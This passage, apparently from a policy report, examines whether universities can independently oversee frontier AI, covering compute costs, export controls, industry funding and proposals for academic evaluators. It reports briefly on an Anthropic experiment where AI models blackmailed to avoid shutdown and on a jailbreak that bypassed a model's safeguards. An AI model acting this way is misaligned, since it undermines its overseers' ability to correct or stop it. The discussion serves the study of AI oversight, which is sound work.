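The main cause was cost. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. In 2023 it spent almost $200 million on computing power for one model, Gemini Ultra. Universities also bought chips, but far fewer than companies did. Harvard announced 384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced 600 and Princeton 300. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000, almost 1,200 times as many as Princeton.

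Most academics have far less computing power than Princeton. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Published papers suggest much the same. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that, among 2025 papers on language processing that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more, and that papers with industry authors tended to report more capacity. About half of that year's papers did not give enough detail to be counted.

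AI researchers moved from universities to industry, where the computing power was. In the best-known study of this shift, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". Pay partly explains the move. When Klyman and colleagues compared salaries, an average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta received $335,000 in total compensation.

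The movement of AI PhDs from universities to industry may since have reversed. According to a third-party summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry. If so, universities are regaining junior staff, though most people who have trained frontier models still work at the companies that build them. The same index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017.

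Companies have also become more secretive, a problem that more GPUs would not solve. In 2025 developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, and several of the largest developers no longer disclose how big their models are. Stanford HAI warned that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims.

### What it costs to test a frontier model

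The computing gap matters less for testing a model than for building one. Suppose a university team of five spends 20 working days testing an unreleased model on 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The developer charges $10 per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The university pays each tester at Meta's rate of $335,000 a year, which comes to about $129,000 for the team over the 20 days. The price and the size of the test are illustrative assumptions. The last column compares the total with the $200 million that Google spent on Gemini Ultra.

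| Tokens per attempt | Model use | Total with staff | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $229,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | $1 million | $1.13 million | 0.6% |
| 100 million | $10 million | $10.13 million | 5% |

The first row might suit short questions and simple software tasks, which a good university could pay for from an ordinary research budget. The last row might suit tests in which a model works by itself for many hours. Those tests would need a large grant or free use of the model, and free use would make the evaluator depend on the developer again.

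The expense grows when an overseer has to test every release. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the three most prolific developers, together released 42 notable models in 2025. Testing them all at the middle rate would cost about $47 million and occupy 16 people full time. Many of the 42 were not frontier models, so a real programme could be smaller, but it would still be a permanent organisation with its own budget and staff. Few academic departments resemble that.

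Looking inside a model requires more hardware. The largest models whose sizes companies have reported have around a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the team would need at least 13 to load the model, not counting the memory it uses while running. Princeton's 300 GPUs would be ample, but the typical academic has only four. For a closed model, the difficulty is persuading the developer to share the weights or let the testers work on its machines.

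Universities are at a much greater disadvantage when they need to train models themselves. For example, to test whether a training method makes a model more deceptive, a researcher would ideally train two versions that differ only in that method. At frontier scale this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can run the experiment on small models, but Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson pointed out that some abilities and faults appear only in large ones. Large training runs also need engineers to deal with failing hardware, and academic groups often have no such staff.

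The 1,000-fold gap in computing power is therefore a strong argument against relying on universities to build rival models as a counterweight, but a weak one against having them evaluate models. Some effective oversight has needed very little computing. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition products, including Microsoft's, made many more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They did this with a carefully chosen set of photographs and access to the products, which were already on sale.

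A shortage of GPUs can still do harm indirectly, by affecting who has an academic career. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to appear in leading venues. A young academic who wants tenure may therefore avoid the cheap, repetitive testing that oversight requires, or choose work for which a company will lend GPUs.

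### Public computing schemes

Governments have responded mainly by sharing computers. In 2024 the United States began piloting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing time, data and software. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science, awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Klyman and colleagues had earlier supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the resource permanent.

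These schemes are small compared with private spending. According to Klyman and colleagues, industry invested more than $340 billion in AI worldwide in 2021, while US agencies provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research. Even the $32 billion a year proposed by a national commission would have been less than a tenth of what industry spent. Some countries have concentrated their resources better, and the same brief praised Switzerland's national supercomputing centre for giving academics access to more than 10,000 advanced GPUs. But Canada's national platform could meet only about 20% of researchers' demand for GPUs in the years before the *Science* study.

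Access to shared computers is also unequal. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The universities with the most staff to apply for time are likely to keep this advantage.

Some universities are building their own systems. The University of California, San Diego, runs TritonGPT, a chatbot on university-controlled computers, and about 20 Californian community college districts and university campuses share computing power over an existing fibre network, according to CalMatters. Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo pointed out that with such systems, no company can change the model in the middle of an experiment. The systems rely largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are useful for developing tests,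 but the most advanced closed models remain on the companies' servers.

Most arguments for these schemes are about research rather than oversight. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of the philanthropic company Emerson Collective, made a typical case in *A massive government investment in academia can unlock the “unknown unknowns” of AI*. He hoped public money would let academics ask questions that companies have no commercial reason to ask.

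### Foreign researchers and export controls

A university that gains access to an unreleased model must also decide who may use it. More than half of new computer science PhDs at American universities go to students on temporary visas, so an evaluation team that excluded foreigners would lose much of the available talent. US export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, can require a university to exclude them, because in some cases the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

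On June 12, 2026, the government applied these controls to a frontier model. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) described the order as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular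 frontier model.

The two products shared one model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and had given Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a limited group. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, wrote for CNN that the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, or way round the safeguards, that gave Fable's users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws and that rival models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge.

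On June 26 the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. The exemption applied to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not cover Fable, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

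The episode lasted less than three weeks, but the legal question remains open. Reddie (2026) argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export rules fit AI models badly because the weights can stay in the United States while people abroad use the model over the internet. The government could send a similar letter about another model, and an evaluation that depended on foreign staff might have to stop halfway.

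Evaluators could have this problem even if the government never restricts a model itself. A successful test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce controlled information. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warned that such a test could release that information to whoever runs it. The most important safety tests therefore carry the greatest legal risk for a foreign tester.

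American universities usually avoid export controls through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning research they intend to publish openly. They can lose the exemption if they accept a sponsor's limits on what they publish or who takes part, and a developer will usually want some limits of this kind before it shares an unreleased model. Many universities also refuse on principle to exclude students from campus research because of their nationality.

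One solution is to do the work off campus, as MIT has long done with most of its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development centre. This would protect secrets, but it would separate the evaluators from most students and many colleagues, and weaken the openness that makes people trust universities. Homeland Security News Wire preferred a published system for vetting individuals according to risk. That seems better than a ban by nationality, which excludes trusted foreign experts and does nothing about careless or disloyal citizens. With vetting, however, the government would still decide who may examine a model.

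### Company money and academic findings

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known attempt to measure how far AI academics depend on technology companies. Its title compares the industry's methods with those of tobacco companies. The Abdallas examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could identify the research funders of only 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The share was also 58% among a smaller group who had published on the ethics of AI. Counting other ties, such as internships and joint appointments, raised it to 32 of 33 in that group.

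These figures show that company money is common at four leading departments. They do not show whether it changed anyone's conclusions, because the study did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. The study also counted support from any point in a career, so a professor who had a small fellowship 15 years earlier could fall into the same category as one with a large current grant. The four universities are unusually attractive to companies, and professors who list their funders may differ from those who do not.

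In a larger 2023 study, *The Elephant in the Room*, Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues analysed 78,187 papers on language processing and found that the presence of company-affiliated authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Companies have since increased their direct support. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a consortium with 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, and committed $50 million in grants, computing credits and access to its models.

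#### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine offers better evidence on whether funding biases research, because many trials address similar questions with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on the subject. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. For example, if 50 of 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of 100 sponsored studies would.

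On standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they did better at concealing which patients received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. But sponsors can also choose a weak competitor for comparison or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reader of the finished paper might not notice either.

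The comparison with drug trials suggests that a professor with a grant from an AI developer is unlikely to invent test scores, and more likely to choose a question the developer finds comfortable or to describe a worrying result gently. Drug trials are an imperfect guide because a manufacturer often designs the trial of its own product, while many academic grants from technology companies have nothing to do with evaluating the sponsor. The evidence is therefore a strong reason to keep a developer from paying for its own evaluation, but a weaker reason to disqualify everyone who once held a company fellowship.

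#### Disclosure, registration and pooled funds

Supporters of industry funding reply that universities can manage the conflict of interest. The simplest method is to disclose it, but academics do so inconsistently, as the 52 unknown cases in the Abdallas' sample show. Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

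Registering a study's methods and main outcomes in advance, as the academics in the Meta election studies did, may work better. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute reported a significant benefit before registration became standard in 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine may have contributed to the fall.

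Pooled funds weaken the tie between individual companies and researchers. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has for decades received roughly equal support from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and neither side chooses the scientists or controls their findings. Industry had attacked two studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed their main results. An AI fund on this model could charge every developer a compulsory fee and let a separate board assign the evaluators. It would limit any one company's influence, but not the influence of the whole industry if companies could withdraw together.

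#### Universities as customers

Universities also pay AI companies, which creates a different conflict. *The University's Soul Has Been Uploaded*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, noted that California State University signed a $16.9 million agreement with OpenAI in 2025. CalMatters reported that the university's contracts with OpenAI now run through 2029 and are worth roughly $56 million. The University of California, a separate system, agreed in an earlier contract to pay OpenAI at least $10 a month for each user of ChatGPT's education version and at least $30 for a more advanced product. At the lower price, 100,000 users would cost at least $12 million a year.

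In late 2026 the University of California announced another deal with OpenAI before they had finalised the purchasing terms. Leaders of the university's faculty senate complained to its president, James Milliken, that he had not properly consulted them. At California State, about 4,000 people signed a petition to end the OpenAI contract, largely because they doubted ChatGPT's answers were reliable enough for teaching.

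A university can often criticise a supplier more freely than a donor, because a customer can take its money elsewhere. It loses some of that freedom as it comes to rely on the supplier's product. In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) described how staff build their routines around one company's system, connect other software to it and store knowledge in it, until leaving means rebuilding much of the university's daily work. He recommended that universities control a layer of software that lets them switch between models. The University of New South Wales is developing something similar alongside ChatGPT accounts for more than 80,000 students and staff.

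The sums are small for university systems with budgets of billions of dollars, and there is no evidence that these contracts have influenced anyone's research. But the contracts would make it awkward for either system to evaluate OpenAI in its own name. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, and a $56 million contract would probably count as significant. A university that wants to oversee a developer could buy from several suppliers or place its evaluators in a separate legal body.

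### Government pressure

Public money frees a university from dependence on companies but exposes it to pressure from politicians. The Stanford Internet Observatory came under such pressure. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, founded it in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms. During the 2020 US election it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and reported some of them to the platforms. Republican politicians accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee demanded documents, activists sued, and Stanford spent heavily on lawyers.

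Stamos left his post in late 2023. In June 2024 Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager, and news outlets reported that the university was winding the centre down. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that work on child safety and some other projects would continue. The centre's founding grants were also running out, so politics may not have been the only cause. Later that month the Supreme Court rejected a related case against the federal government because the plaintiffs lacked standing. By then the election research had ended, and defending it had become so expensive that opponents had not needed to show it was wrong.

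The Trump administration put much more money at risk in 2025. In March it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia University, citing the university's handling of antisemitism. Columbia agreed in July to pay more than $200 million and accept outside monitoring, and regained most of the money. In April Harvard refused demands on hiring, admissions and governance, and the government froze more than $2 billion of its research funding. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was illegal, and the government appealed. Officials also suspended $584 million in grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, and a judge later ordered them to restore the funding.

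None of these disputes concerned AI oversight. But in April 2025 the NSF cancelled grants for research on misinformation, among other subjects, because they no longer matched its priorities. A government could also cancel funding for a programme that tests AI models because it wants a domestic company to succeed or dislikes what the testers find.

The freezes also affected researchers who had nothing to do with the disputes, including those studying cancer and infectious diseases. A university president who must protect hundreds of millions of dollars in medical grants has a reason to restrain a small AI evaluation centre whose findings anger the White House. Funding the centre with private donations would not fully protect it, because the government could still punish the rest of the university.

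A rich university can resist political pressure for longer. Harvard had an endowment of more than $50 billion, which it could use to replace some grants while it fought in court. Most universities have no such reserve, and they now compete for fewer grants. The NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of applications, down from 26%.

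## The first proposals for universities to oversee AI, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, thought a moratorium was an overreaction. In *Colleges and universities are important stakeholders for regulating large language models* (2024), which he submitted in May 2023, he proposed that companies offer their chatbots to university campuses before the public.

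Few other proposals from these years gave universities such a direct role in deciding who could use AI. Most would have given academics better laboratories, legal protection or more influence on lawmakers.

### A trial on campus

The Future of Life Institute had also recommended outside audits, national AI agencies, control over access to computing power and strict legal liability. Dubljević objected that these policies relied on industry and government and gave universities and the public no meaningful role. He also thought Italy's ban on ChatGPT that spring had solved nothing. Italy's regulator had complained that OpenAI could not check users' ages, but universities already check ages when they issue accounts.

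His scheme has three steps.

1. Companies give students, staff, faculty and perhaps alumni full access to their language models. Users log in through the university, so the company does not need to collect proof of their age and identity.
2. Industry, government and academia assess misuse and unintended effects while people on campus use the models. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve university research on human subjects, adapt their procedures to research with AI tools.
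3. Access widens to anyone with a public library account, because libraries can also check who their users are.

The scheme covers only software such as chatbots. Dubljević wanted stricter rules for self-driving cars, care robots and other machines that can injure people.

Controlling the logins would give universities some power, since a company that could reach its first users only through campuses would have a reason to listen to complaints. Universities would also see how thousands of people used a model in ordinary life, which a laboratory test can't show. Dubljević hoped the logs would help catch plagiarism, but they could also reveal what students had asked about their health or politics, a problem he did not discuss.

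The paper is only two pages long and leaves out most of the procedural detail. It does not name anyone to decide when the second step is over, or explain what happens if the company thinks a model is safe and the university disagrees. It also gives companies little reason to give up their other customers. The trial would begin after a developer had trained the model, and the review boards would examine research on campus rather than the developer's own work. Universities would therefore evaluate models and share control over public access, but they would have no say over training or internal use.

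Dubljević expected critics to call the scheme elitist. American colleges and universities enrol about 19 million people, less than 6% of the population. He replied that any policy needs a trial first, and that the moratorium would have given the public no access at all. The second point misdescribes the letter, which asked developers to pause training more powerful systems and would have left ChatGPT available. His scheme would have restricted ordinary users more than the moratorium would have. By the time the paper appeared, anyone with an internet connection had been able to use ChatGPT for more than a year.

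Staged access makes more sense for a new and unusually dangerous model. Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos in 2026, but the company and later the Commerce Department chose its members.

### Public laboratories and an "AI telescope"

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed the letter that Dubljević opposed. He also thought regulation would not be enough, because some countries would have weak rules and criminals would ignore any rules. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) he proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies to defend against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them to. The laboratories would build defensive AI systems more capable than the rogue ones.

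The laboratories would be non-profits, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. Bengio argued that investors would push a company to keep its discoveries to itself and to neglect safe systems with few commercial uses, and that a government might use its laboratory's discoveries against other countries or domestic opponents. He wanted several laboratories so that, if one country stopped being a democracy or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have similarly powerful AI. An umbrella organisation would set common rules and might pool computing power.

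Universities would not run the network in this design. Bengio's *NAIAC written statement* (2023), for a committee that advised the US government on AI, said that the network's laboratories would work much like academic ones, except that their research would be classified and shared only within the network. Universities would receive more money for open research on safety. The network would be a counterweight to companies but would have no right to inspect them. It would also need oversight, since it would build some of the most powerful AI in the world. Bengio recognised this danger and wanted several countries to provide checks, but he left the details open.

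In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains rather than acts and that can restrain more autonomous systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. It is a single organisation and far less ambitious than an alliance of state-funded laboratories.

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted academics to build frontier models themselves. In *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, he compared the computing centre they would need to a telescope, because he regards intelligence as a natural phenomenon that scientists should study directly. He thought shared university clusters costing $10 million to $100 million would be at least ten times too small. He modelled the centre on the James Webb Space Telescope, which has a lifetime cost of around $10 billion, and the Large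 Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Permanent staff would run the centre, and thousands of academic laboratories would take part.

Baldi's plan would provide research capacity. Scientists could study dangerous behaviour in models they had trained themselves, without a company's permission, but they would learn about a company's own model only by analogy. The plan would also struggle to keep up with industry. The telescope's lifetime cost is about 3% of what industry invested in AI in 2021 alone, and Baldi admitted that the project would need to move unusually fast and would compete directly with companies. He suggested that it seek their cooperation on data, hardware and training, which could weaken its independence.

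Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four international bodies, each based on existing ones.

| Body | Precedent | Main task | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel | Establish what experts agree on | Little research to assess; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International civil aviation and nuclear agencies | Set standards and perhaps monitor compliance | Slow procedures; persuading states to join |
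| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | CERN | Research ways to make AI safer | Access to models; drawing staff away from developers |

Academia could take part in these bodies, along with governments, companies and non-profits. The governance organisation is the closest to a gatekeeper, because its monitoring could include audits and licences. Academics would probably be most involved in the commission and the safety project, neither of which would have power over developers.

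Ho and colleagues also addressed companies' fear that outsiders with deep access, including academic evaluators, will copy a model or learn how to build one. Researchers can develop many tests with the access an ordinary customer has. Those who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but they may not need the newest model. An academic group could therefore do useful work on older models, though it would still have to show that its findings applied to current ones.

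The more awkward objection is that safety researchers may do better work inside a company, where they can see how colleagues build the models. Ho and colleagues suggested dual appointments as a remedy, but these would make the independence test harder to pass. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the problem well and may have sympathized with the employers.

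### A safe harbour for testers

By 2024 many academics were testing AI models without an invitation from the companies that made them, and some feared punishment for it. The companies' terms of service banned misuse, and a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to type the same requests a criminal would. The companies could suspend the researcher's account or sue.

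In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked the main AI developers for a legal safe harbour, to protect researchers who test their systems from lawsuits, and a technical one, to protect them from account suspensions. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter.

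Some companies already invited selected researchers to test their models. Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes an inadequate substitute because they represented too few communities, had too little money and depended on the companies' interests. In a talk about *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre added that researchers who lost their accounts had no clear way to appeal.

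The proposal was modeled on computer security. Many software companies promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws responsibly, and the US Justice Department has its own safeguards for such research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* pointed out that AI safety researchers have no comparable protection. The analogy is weaker for AI flaws that no company can fix quickly.

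A safe harbour would particularly help universities, which have many people willing to test products but lawyers who dislike risk. It would also leave academics free to choose their own questions. But it is a voluntary promise not to retaliate, which a company could withdraw, and it doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or training records.

### Scores for openness

Academics at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their main models. They can do this without a promise from any company. The team sets 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals its main sources of training data, and awards a point for each one the company satisfies. Developers can dispute their scores before publication.

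Ten developers averaged 37 in the first index, in October 2023. The average rose to 58 in May 2024, largely because companies sent the team information they had not published before. Every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new, so an academic index with no legal force made companies more open, at least for a few months.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, then reported that the average score had fallen to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These are still the latest scores reported in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*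 (October 13, 2026).

Companies changed less than the drop in the average suggests. The team had rewritten the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and had added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

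Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted developers that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The academics had to collect the information on six companies themselves, and the whole edition took a year. Bad publicity seems to be enough to keep the largest developers from the bottom of the ranking, but not to make them compete for a high rank.

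A more basic limit of the index as a form of oversight is that a company can earn a point by describing its tests, even if the tests found serious problems. Transparency does help other overseers, who need to know what a company did before they can judge it. For instance, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model's abilities. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

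### What universities asked for in 2025

Some later statements that sound like calls for oversight ask instead for research capacity. In October 2025 the four leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*. They complained that company laboratories had become secretive, and noted that Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on some papers. They asked for open data and models, more computing power, and large teams of academics and software engineers across several universities. These teams might find faults in commercial models, but the four leaders did not ask for access to developers' internal work or any part in developers' decisions.

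NTU's *Why higher education cannot leave AI governance to industry* (2025), by the Singapore-based education researchers Looi Chee Kit and Wong Lung Hsiang, proposes safeguards for the AI that universities use themselves, for example to advise students or predict who will drop out. It begins with an Anthropic experiment in which AI models in a simulated company sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Looi and Wong call for human supervision, a clear way to switch systems off, and trials before wide use. These measures would make universities more careful customers, but the paper doesn't ask for research capacity or oversight of developers.

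The word "oversight" can describe very limited duties. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) gave academics a crucial role in the "responsible oversight of AI", but the tasks it listed were studying risks, sharing knowledge and advising lawmakers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to giving universities an oversight role. It recommended independent audits of the models that scientists use in research, and called universities the "obvious hosts" if public bodies were to evaluate such models. Universities would then evaluate only models used in research, where they are also expert users.

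### No product to sell

The most common argument for universities is that they have no commercial stake in AI. Krikorian and Stanford's institute both made it in support of academic research. Although incomplete, the argument is correct, because a university does not lose a product launch when its researchers find that a model is dangerous.

But universities do sell things, including research discoveries. Stanford made about $336 million by selling Google shares it had received for licensing the search technology its students invented. Company grants and software contracts create further ties. Even a donor outside the AI industry can develop a financial interest in it. Carissa Véliz told Times Higher Education that a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, had kept her Oxford institute free of ties to AI companies. Blackstone has since become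 a major owner of data centres, which profit from the growth of AI. There is no sign that this has influenced anyone at Oxford, but it shows how hard it is to find money with no connection to the industry.

Besides money, academics want access, attention and jobs. A researcher with access to an unreleased model can write papers that nobody else can, and may soften criticism to keep that access. Another may exaggerate a danger, because alarming findings attract attention. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, explained that the team had finalised the scores beforehand, and had a colleague review his contributions. That was a sensible response, but the team could not have required him to turn down the job.

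*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about giving an AI supervisor the power to stop a developer, recommended stronger rules that would require supervisors to declare their interests, serve fixed terms, and wait before going to work for a company. A university could impose these rules on a few senior reviewers. It would have more trouble imposing them on the doctoral students who would do much of the testing, because many of them hope to work for a developer as soon as they graduate.

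### Freedom to publish and the need for secrecy

Tenured professors can publish unwelcome findings without fearing dismissal, a protection few company employees have, and universities reward publication. But only about a quarter of American academics held full-time tenured posts in 2021. Daily testing is more often the work of students, junior researchers and engineers on short contracts, whom their university would have to protect in some other way.

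The academic habit of publishing also causes problems. Developers will hesitate to show their methods to people whose careers depend on publishing what they know. Some findings are also dangerous to share, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. Bengio thought research on defences against rogue AI should not be published academically, because criminals and the AI systems themselves could read it.

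An overseer can publish its conclusions without publishing everything it saw. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that auditors in other industries already do this when they handle confidential information. A university could report that a model had helped beginners complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, say how large the effect was, and show the prompts only to the developer and a government agency.

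This works, but it has drawbacks for academics in particular. Other scientists can't repeat an experiment whose methods are secret, so readers have to trust the evaluator much as they trust an auditor. A young researcher also gets less credit for a confidential report than for a paper, so a university that wanted good people to do this work would have to count such reports in promotion decisions.

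### Many disciplines and a long life

AI affects medicine, law, politics and much else, and universities have departments for all of these. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Times Higher Education that he saw no other place where social scientists, psychologists and lawyers could study the effects together. The transparency index's advisory board brings disciplines together on a small scale, with professors of computer science, law, political philosophy and economics.

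The argument is strongest for slow social effects, such as what happens to people who come to depend on a chatbot that seems conscious, and weaker for urgent technical tests. To find out whether a model can hack into a bank, an overseer mostly needs security specialists and software engineers, and Stanford's institute admitted that universities don't have enough engineers. Companies and governments can also hire lawyers and psychologists, but universities already employ them and let them choose what to study. However, departments often reward them for working separately.

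The Linux Foundation argued that universities are suited to following an AI system's effects over many years, because a company may cut such research when its budget or market changes. Universities last a long time, but most of their research projects depend on grants of a few years and on students who leave. The Stanford Internet Observatory was wound down after five years, while the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has lasted since 1988 with steady government support.

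### Review boards and speed

Dubljević argued that universities already have working overseers in their institutional review boards. He contrasted them with the ethics teams at technology companies, which he thought had failed because they lacked independence and authority. Microsoft, for example, had laid off one such team in March 2023. A review board can refuse to let a study begin, a power most AI evaluators lack.

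However, the boards protect the people who take part in research, not the public. Under US rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge when they weigh risks. A board could require informed consent from volunteers who test a chatbot, but it would not normally consider the danger that the chatbot will later help somebody make a weapon. Membership is also a weakness, because a board needs at least five members but only one must come from outside the institution.

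Review boards also do not automatically cover a company's experiments. In 2012 Facebook changed what almost 690,000 users saw in their feeds to find out whether emotions spread between them. Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell's board decided that the experiment did not fall under its programme because Facebook had carried it out for its own purposes. For review boards to oversee AI developers, lawmakers would have to change whom the boards protect and whose work they can examine, which would in effect create new bodies.

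They would also have to work faster. Full reviews often take weeks, and academic publishing takes longer. Dubljević's two-page paper on an urgent question took nine months from submission to acceptance. He wanted scrutiny in proportion to risk, so that minor projects would not wait behind serious ones. That would reduce waiting, but the developers in the greatest hurry would be those with the most dangerous models, which would still need the longest reviews.

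Universities can work quickly when they skip their usual procedures. For example, the transparency team published its second index seven months after the first. Ho and colleagues suggested pairing slow standard-setting bodies with faster groups of experts, and academics could form such groups. But an overseer that must answer within days needs people who are free from teaching, which again means permanent staff.

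### Public trust and a democratic mandate

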